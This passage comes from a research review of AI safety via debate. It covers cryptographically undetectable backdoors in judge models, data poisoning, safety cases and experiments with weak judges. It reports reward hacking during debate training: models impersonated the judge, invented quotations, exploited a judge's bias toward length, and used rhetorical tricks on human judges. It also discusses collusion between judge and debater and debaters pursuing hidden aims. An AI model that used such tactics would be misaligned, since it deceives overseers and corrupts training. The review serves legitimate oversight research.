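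They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply in part that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers a different approach, but it doesn't make the guarantee strong. In their example, a model may be wrong with probability ε at each of n steps, so a proven plan works with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

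They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for a guarantee. This doesn't seem to follow, because a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Cryptography shows that models can have faults that no practical test can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it very slightly. A debater with the key to a judge model's backdoor could similarly win with any argument by changing a few words or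 spaces.

One of their constructions works for any model. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a hidden valid signature and, if it finds one, gives the output the attacker wants. They prove that if the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, however they choose their queries. Running 300,000 tests on a judge would therefore be no better than running 300 for exposing such a backdoor. Seeing some of the transcripts that trigger it wouldn't help anyone without the key write a new one.

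Someone who read the weights might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for certain simple training methods, the trainer can prevent this too by running the agreed method on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even with full access to the weights, the data and those random numbers. For random Fourier features, one of these methods, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. This is true if standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer assumes that it is hard to detect a particular kind of sparse pattern in noisy data. Cryptographers rely on assumptions like these, but nobody has proved them.

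This is an obstacle to certifying models from their weights alone. Suppose an ideal training method produced models that small input changes could never fool, and someone had an undetectable backdoor for that method. An efficient certifier that passed the honestly trained models would pass the backdoored ones just as often, because it couldn't tell them apart.

The theorems concern a malicious trainer, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such faults, and the result about reading the weights does not extend to language models. A developer could verify how the model was made by supplying the random numbers itself or by requiring a proof that the trainer followed the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take the trainer far more work than training alone, and that they don't cover a trainer hired for its expertise, since the client then has no fixed procedure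 to check. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor if the developer knows how much the attacker changes them. The signature-based backdoor can survive some extra training.

A company that trains its own judge has fewer outsiders to worry about. But if an earlier AI model runs the training, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, that model has the same opportunity as the bank's contractor.

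The outlook for defenders is more encouraging when attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a hidden rule that decides which inputs trigger the bad behaviour, where the attacker can convey the rule only through the labels on examples. If training on m such examples installs the rule in a model, then that training is a way to learn the rule. A defender with m labelled examples and access to the model can repeat the training and obtain a working copy of the rule. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

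Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When recovering the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

To recover the backdoor's rule, the defender needs to have seen about as many triggers as the attacker used. Kaneko treats this as a separate problem from discovering that a backdoor exists. A developer who has never noticed a verdict caused by a trigger has no triggers to learn from. With enough triggers, the developer could block the whole rule instead of one phrase at a time. The result is compatible with the earlier theorems, because Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker works through the random numbers or the weights and doesn't rely on labels.

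### Does a small judge with a narrow task help?

A judge is usually smaller than the debaters and only picks a winner, so a proof takes less work. But the smallest useful judge is still far larger than any model with a complete proof. Inspection can also miss a fault in a small model, since one of the undetectable backdoors is in a network with a single hidden layer.

The narrow task has only two possible outputs but still a huge number of inputs. A leaf question of 50 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10²³⁵ possible forms, compared with the 16.8 million inputs that Gross and colleagues could check one by one. The developer could allow only questions in a fixed form, such as "Is this number prime?" Then H\* would have a formal definition, which would make proof easier. But an ordinary program could answer such questions, as in the 2018 theory, so the judge model would be unnecessary.

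A developer can still state some useful properties of a judge without H\*. For example, swapping the labels A and B should not change which argument wins. The developer can guarantee this by running the judge on both versions and counting the verdict only if the same argument wins both times. An ordinary program can also delete the debaters' names, limit the judge's output to a single bit and erase its memory after each debate. Relatedly, Dalrymple and colleagues advise specifying safety for a whole system when its parts are hard to specify.

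These guarantees hold for every transcript, including ones nobody has thought of, and they remove some of the ways a judge could favour one side. They don't make the judge accurate, because it could believe in the same invented standard whichever way round it read the debate. A debater could also still reveal its identity to a colluding judge through its choice of words.

A safety case can combine partial guarantees like these with test results and evidence about the judge's abilities. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments may together make a decent case even if each has flaws. Suppose a developer has three arguments that the judge is reliable, each with a 20% chance of being mistaken. If they are independent, the chance that all three are mistaken is 0.8%. But if there is a 5% chance that all three rely on the same faulty human verdicts, that chance is at least 5%.

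A safety case also contains claims that must all be true, and doubts about them add up. With ten independent claims, each 95% likely, the chance that all hold is about 60%. Buhl and colleagues recommend assigning probabilities to the claims in a real safety case for a deployed system. Their sketch diagrams each claim with its supporting evidence, and they leave a box blank where they don't yet know what the evidence would be. A safety case's conclusion applies to one system in one setting, so a developer that changes the judge, the debaters or the kind of question has to check which claims still hold.

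## Do weaker models judge debates accurately?

Nobody can yet prove that a judge model rules correctly, so the evidence has to come from tests. In the simplest tests, two capable models that haven't been trained against the judge argue about questions with known answers. A weaker model or a person gives a verdict, and the experimenters count how often the verdict is right.

In the 2018 proposal, researchers inferred from complexity theory that a judge would need some minimum ability. In 2019, Irving and Askell argued that developers should run experiments with people to find out whether human judges are above that threshold.

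In the first experiments to show clear gains from debate, the judge's disadvantage was that it couldn't read a text the debaters could. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped both people and weaker models, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness raised the judges' accuracy further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, so some of the gain probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

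An overseer can often read the whole program or proof and still miss the mistake. When Kenton and colleagues tested judges in that position in 2024, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One copy of a model, the proposer, answers a question. Another copy, the critic, is free to agree or disagree and explains why. After two rounds of speeches, the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. Both debaters can win. The paper compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

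The tasks were 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The larger Qwen model solved 74% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved all its answers would be right 74% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

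In the table, the numbers ending in B are model sizes in billions of parameters. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the answer itself when it reached the right verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (p < 0.001) | 99% → 98% |
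| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (p < 0.001) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (p = 0.003) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers. The Qwen3.5-35B judge approved about 60% of wrong programs after consultancy and about a third after debate, without rejecting more correct programs. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer correct answers, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But judges still approved many wrong answers, and Opus 4.5 approved nearly half of the wrong grids even with a critic.

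One programming problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a case with three nodes and a requested total of 3, found that no three-node tree has a total below 5, and rejected the program. Debate is meant to let a judge settle a question about a whole program by checking one small claim, as it did here.

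### Why two judges gained nothing

Every model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them. The debaters solved 60–74% of the tasks but judged 76–91% of proposed answers correctly. Even so, the critic didn't help in the last two pairings, because it was little or no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge scored slightly higher than the critic in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points lower in the smaller Qwen pairing.

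The same two judges also checked answers less often when a critic took part. In one case, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic named that input but misreported what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge then wrote a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for 0, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's informal account of the same experiments, concludes that debate helped when the judge was above "a capabilities threshold". If that means the ability to solve the task, the figures don't support it well. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The puzzles are harder, so the two solve rates aren't directly comparable. But among the programming judges, the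 one that debate helped solved 65% of the problems alone, only slightly more than gpt-oss-20B.

A threshold in the ability to check somebody else's claim fits better. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only five pairings and the same two failed on both counts. The experiment can't show whether a diligent judge would have gained from a poor critic, or a careless judge from a good one. Another model, Claude Opus, produced the checking rates by labelling samples of transcripts, and the researchers hadn't yet compared its labels with human ones. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 82% to 31%, but the exact rates could be wrong.

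### How much of the gain is due to debate?

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on how badly the judge did without a critic. The researchers first told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to verify the program independently. They later removed these and related instructions, and also tried the larger Qwen model as judge.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain, in points |
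|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

About half of the original gain disappeared when the smaller judge received simpler instructions. The sceptical instructions seem to have led it to reject correct programs. In one debate, both debaters rightly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that the previous line of code prevented.

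Debate scores were nearly the same across the four versions. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge scored slightly higher with a critic (0.847) than the larger judge did without one (0.820). This supports the hope behind debate, that a weak judge with help can match a stronger judge working alone. Giving the smaller judge two independent consultants raised its score only to 0.717, not significantly above its score with one, so extra text doesn't explain the result.

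Much of the judges' accuracy came from the critics, however. On the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The critics could take whichever side they believed, and they were right about 89% of the time for Qwen, 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78% for Opus 4.6. A judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check the critic's claims, but the scores alone don't show this. Checking matters because a judge that only copies the critic is wrong whenever the critic lies.

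Some errors remained despite the critic because both the judge and the critic accepted the proposer's way of seeing the problem. In 89–100% of the cases where the judge wrongly approved a puzzle answer, it adopted the proposer's rule and worked through its examples without properly testing the rule. Critics usually made the same mistake when they endorsed a wrong answer, so these errors follow a clear pattern and are systematic.

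Rebuttals made no measurable difference to how well the judges performed. With the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's first message. With the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, without improving the judge's score. The tasks may have been too small for rebuttals to help. In theory, later rounds narrow a dispute that is too large for the judge, but a critic can often describe what is wrong with a short program in one message. The researchers caution that rebuttals could still be useful in training.

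These scores depend on a reliable answer key. In the team's earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this mostly to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task described a range of dates as including both ends, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's approvals were scored as errors. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. Research proposals and other open-ended work have no such tests, so mistakes in the answer key would be harder to find.

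### People and models judging the same claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, compares people and weaker AI models as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and concluded they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for their assigned statements, taking three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models.

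The main human result comes from 92 people who judged a debate. Before it, 38 of them (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did, a significant rise (p = 0.028). Nineteen people changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Another 80 people took part in consultancy instead, where they heard only one side. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

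An accuracy of 57.6% is still low. Someone tossing a coin for 92 questions would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The human judges improved from below chance, probably because the researchers had deliberately made the false statements plausible. Another 232 people in the study read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. Across both groups, the number who were right rose from 157 of 324 (48%) before the debate to 190 (59%) afterwards, which is much harder to put down to luck.

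For models, the change depended on which one was judging:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
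| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The paper's title describes how much judges improved, which is different from how accurate they were. Most of the models ended up more accurate than the people because they started far ahead, probably having seen the facts in their training data. They also had less room to improve. Debate removed a net 28% of people's errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's. On these questions, a developer who wanted accurate verdicts would choose GPT-5.2 over the human volunteers. The results are weaker evidence of how either would do on questions the judge doesn't already know the answer to, which are the questions debate is for.

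The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy after debate was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that debate makes that judge less accurate. Sonnet's accuracy fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), but its accuracy after debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy after consultancy.

Gemma's accuracy did fall, because the small open models favoured whichever argument came first. The researchers showed them every debate in both orders. After the debate, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. Running each debate in both orders would expose this bias. Sonnet showed no significant effect of order when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

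### Judges with false beliefs

To remove the models' initial advantage, the researchers instructed some model judges to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and gave others the true belief. Across both groups, the models' initial accuracy was near 50%, much like that of the human judges.

Debate then raised the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001) and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022). GPT-5.2's overall accuracy barely changed, because it rose from 86% to 99% among judges with the true belief but fell from 17% to 6% among those with the false one, even though one debater was arguing for the truth. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who started with a false general belief, although with only 45 of them this rise was not significant on its own.

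This looks like the belief bias raised as a concern in the 2018 proposal, but the models may only have been following instructions. Their instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false view might have weighed the arguments badly or chosen to stay in character. The result is better evidence about how judges respond to such prompts than about beliefs they acquired in training.

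People's confidence helped predict whether they were right. Among those who had read a debate, 61% were right, rising to 74% among those whose confidence was 75 or more. At 85 or more, 75% were right, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. A developer could use people's confidence to decide which verdicts to discard or send to an expert, but couldn't safely do the same with the models that held assigned beliefs, because their confidence followed the belief. When the belief was false, these models were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

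### Do groups judge better?

The researchers also combined individual human verdicts into 72 sets of three. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both gains). When people instead discussed the debate in groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

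Voting helps about as much as simple arithmetic predicts. If each person is right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 63% of the time. Reaching 99% this way would take roughly 180 people per question, and even that assumes independent errors. A false statement written to sound plausible is likely to mislead many people at once.

Voting helped little on panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, some with true beliefs and some with false ones. Requiring the judges to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). The drop came from panels where most judges held the true belief. After the debate, the majority on these panels was right 92.6% of the time, but the agreed verdict was right only 81.9% of the time, partly because the researchers counted a failure to agree as an error.

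When three-judge panels did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%). Minority judges who were right appeared to change their answers more often than those who were wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for confidence and corrected for the number of tests.

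Deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in panels of seven drawn from five models, while panels of seven copies of Sonnet showed a small, non-significant fall. The members of the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personalities. A developer could gain more accuracy by choosing a better single judge, since GPT-5.2 reached 90.4% when it hadn't been given a false belief.

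### How weak were the judges?

Both studies measure the capability gap crudely. The October study relies on public leaderboards to show that Opus 4.5 is more capable than its judges, and it doesn't report how often Opus would have answered the questions correctly itself. The gap between Opus and recent judges such as GPT-5.2 may have been small. The May study compares how often debater and judge solve the same tasks, which is more direct but covers only one skill.

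The October study tentatively suggests that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large, as Kenton and colleagues' results had hinted. Sonnet may have been too close to the debaters to learn from them, and the small open models too weak to evaluate what they read. People don't fit this account easily, because they improved even though, by the study's estimate, they were probably the furthest behind the debaters. The size of the gap may not be the only explanation, since people and models differ in other ways too. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging debates may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly.

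The October study also assigned an advocate to the false statement in every debate. In the May study, no participant had to defend a claim it thought false, so the critic usually argued for the truth. This may explain part of the difference between their results, because a judge can safely follow an honest critic but has to work out which of two assigned advocates is right.

The judges in both studies ruled on whole programs, puzzles or factual claims, so neither study measures accuracy on leaf questions. In the May study, judges were wrong in 8–22% of full debates, far above the one error in 100,000 that the example with 1,024 leaf questions required. But a properly narrowed question should be easier to judge than a whole program. The closest thing to a leaf question in these transcripts is a critic's claim about a single input, such as what a program prints for 0. Some judges checked such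 claims correctly, but gpt-oss-20B invented a line of code instead.

### Accuracy and good faith

That invented line also shows why accuracy scores are not evidence of good faith. A judge colluding with the proposer could have written the same false table with the same 99% confidence. Nothing in the study suggests that gpt-oss-20B was colluding, and carelessness is a much simpler explanation. But the verdict, the stated reasons and the overall pattern of errors would look the same either way. After debate, this judge approved wrong programs in 13.5% of all cases and rejected correct ones in 3.4%, and that lean towards the proposer could come from deference or favouritism.

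A high score wouldn't show that a judge can be trusted either. The answers can be checked, a program against hidden tests and a claim about supersonic flight against the historical record, so even a dishonest judge would have reason to get them right. GPT-5.2's 90.4% is therefore evidence only of its competence.

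## Do weaker judges stay accurate when debaters are trained to win?

Training rewards debaters for exploiting a judge's systematic errors, so tests with untrained debaters don't show how accurate the judge will be during training. Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting these errors instead of by being right.

In an early experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

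### Training with and without an opponent

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more direct test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In their experiment, one model learns to play two parts. As "Alice", it writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem. As "Bob", it criticises that solution. Both reason in private first, and the judge sees only the problem, the solution and the critique. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct, and the votes are averaged. If six of the eight favour Alice, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25.

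The model being trained to debate is in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights fixed, and it can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The debating model starts out solving slightly fewer but soon overtakes the judge, as a new generation of AI would overtake the older one that judges it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where the answers replaced the judge. In another comparison, Alice trained on the judge's verdicts without Bob to object.

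| Source of Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% | falls |
| judge, after Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% | stays near the peak |
| correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | levels off |

Every model trained without an opponent learned to hack the judge. Each model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice adopted an authoritative tone, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of Alice's solutions contained these impersonations by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

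With Bob as an opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% when training on the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when training on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, though the gain was only about two points. The researchers' analysis gives a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than that of training on the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

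They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so can't know to stop training then. With debate, stopping late reduces accuracy much less.

One result suggests why hacking is so hard to avoid. When the researchers trained the models on a fifth of the problems, their ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than their ability to solve them. This may be because a trick that fools the judge can work on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some. A few hackable problems in the training data could therefore do disproportionate damage.

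It is less clear how much Bob's own training matters. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful ones. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

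### The opponent learns to hack the judge too

Bob earns more whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. The default prompt instructed Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training, but rarely conceded anything by the end. Some of its critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. Prompting Bob instead to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour.

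When Bob had no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. They believe that hacking the judge is "the default outcome" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players in ways like this. However, the limit could stop Bob from explaining a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words.

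The researchers had the correct answers, so they could see that unlimited critiques were ruining Alice's accuracy. A developer training a model to write research proposals would see Bob winning nearly every debate, which is a warning sign, but couldn't easily tell whether Bob was hacking the judge or the proposals were bad. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth on such tasks, but the developer would then have to trust that model.

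They accept that Bob may lie as long as Alice's solutions become correct, and they compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But they are troubled that Bob relied so much on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against Alice.

These tactics worked better on a weaker judge. In a second experiment, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. Without an opponent, Alice hacked this judge faster than the original one. Bob's critique slowed the decline in Alice's accuracy, and letting her reply slowed it further, so that her accuracy nearly matched what debate had achieved with the stronger judge. But Bob now regularly invented quotations from Alice's solution, and when Alice couldn't reply, the judge was easily swayed, even though it could have checked the quotations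 against the solution.

A further test compared Bob's ability to classify solutions with its ability to persuade the judge. The researchers fixed Alice's solutions and used the correct answers to reward Bob. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that an untrained critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does. The Google DeepMind result indicates that better classification may not be enough, because the critic also needs a judge that responds to good reasons. The researchers suspect that their judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to persuasion.

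### Better answers from a worsening judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also with mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse as training continued. They point out that the debaters could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the debaters' private reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' own experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

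Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on how differently the judge treats right and wrong answers. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution after hearing the critic, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Training rewards correct solutions over wrong ones whenever *a* is greater than *b*.

Suppose that 80% of solutions are correct, and that correct solutions win 90% of the time (*a*) and wrong ones 50% of the time (*b*). The judge is then right 82% of the time, and a correct solution is 40 points more likely to win than a wrong one. Suppose the critic then learns to discredit almost everything, so that *a* falls to 40% and *b* to 5%. The judge is right only 51% of the time, but a correct solution is still 35 points more likely to win. Debate can therefore tolerate a critic that lies, as long as real objections persuade the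 judge more often than invented ones. If both are equally persuasive, *a* equals *b* and training no longer favours correct solutions.

### Rhetorical tricks and human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, tests whether people resist such tactics better. The researchers took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models debate who was guilty, with one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debate had six speeches, two of which gave background.

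For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered debate, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases: anchoring (giving too much weight to whatever comes first), overlooking logical fallacies, trusting professional jargon, and preferring longer arguments. Half of the rewrites helped the debater who was right, and half helped the one who was wrong. The researchers then asked 369 people to judge one debate each, with a bonus for naming the culprit.

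The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for each of the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, and the study was too small to show whether one works better than another.

An effect of this size matters because the judges were barely better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the true accuser spoke first and 41% when the true accuser spoke second, or about 52% overall. A debater accusing an innocent suspect would therefore win about 48% of the time. Adding 8.6 points brings that to about 57%, so a debater who lied with these tricks would win more often than one who told the truth without them. An honest debater could offset this by using the same tricks, but then training would teach both sides rhetoric.

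The experiment is better evidence of human judges' weakness than of how well an opponent can protect them. The researchers changed only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the other side's from the plain debate, so nobody in the debate could point out that an argument rested on a fallacy or that the jargon was empty. A trained opponent would have a strong incentive to point out such flaws.

Some evidence suggests that this would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people may find it easier to see manipulation in a side they have already rejected.

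The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none away, which probably makes the tricks more effective than average rhetoric. Training also selects for whatever sways the judge, but it uses the actual judge and many more attempts, so the estimate could be too low for a trained debater. The models in the study used tricks because the researchers told them to, and the study doesn't show that training would lead to the same ones.

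### Would a jury be harder to hack?

If a debater's trick fools one judge, other judges might outvote that judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises a theoretical case for diverse juries by Voudouris and colleagues (2026). They argue that a jury has to be accurate on the worst claims a debater can find, because accuracy on average claims gives little protection.

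Condorcet's theorem is the classic mathematical model of a jury. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: the jurors choose between two options, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and decide independently. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, but if the jurors are more likely to be wrong than right, it becomes almost certain to be wrong.

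The chance that a juror errs depends on the argument, and the debaters choose the arguments. Suppose one trick fools 40% of people and another fools 60%. The first would fool a majority of a randomly chosen jury of 101 people about 2% of the time, and the second about 98%. The jury therefore nearly eliminates the first trick but makes the second far more likely to succeed than it would be against a single judge. Training would then move debaters from the first to the second. A large jury is safe only if every argument a debater can find fools fewer than half of the people or models from which the developer draws the jurors.

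A common way to measure whether jurors make the same mistakes is the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for K judges who each err with probability ε. The variance of the share of wrong votes is proportional to

ε(1 − ε)·[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

This variance shrinks towards zero as K grows if the judges are independent, but if they are correlated it never falls below ρ·ε(1 − ε). By this measure, K correlated judges are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two, and even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than 2.3. This limit affects panels of current models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the panel.

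The correlation between jurors' errors, ρ, may be low when a developer measures it on existing debates but rise once debaters are trained against the jury. When the majority verdict sets the reward, a trick has to fool two of three jurors to win the debate. Training therefore favours arguments that exploit weaknesses the jurors share, which makes the jurors' errors more correlated. Mixing people with models from different companies should leave fewer shared weaknesses, but it can't guarantee that there are none.

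### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

Even if the judge resists all these tricks and every verdict is correct, a debater can still use the debate for another purpose, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In one of their examples, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance is to blame. Many facts would prove the bridge unsafe. By choosing the ones that hint at neglect, the debater can win honestly and also influence what the judge believes about the cause, which the judge wasn't asked to decide.

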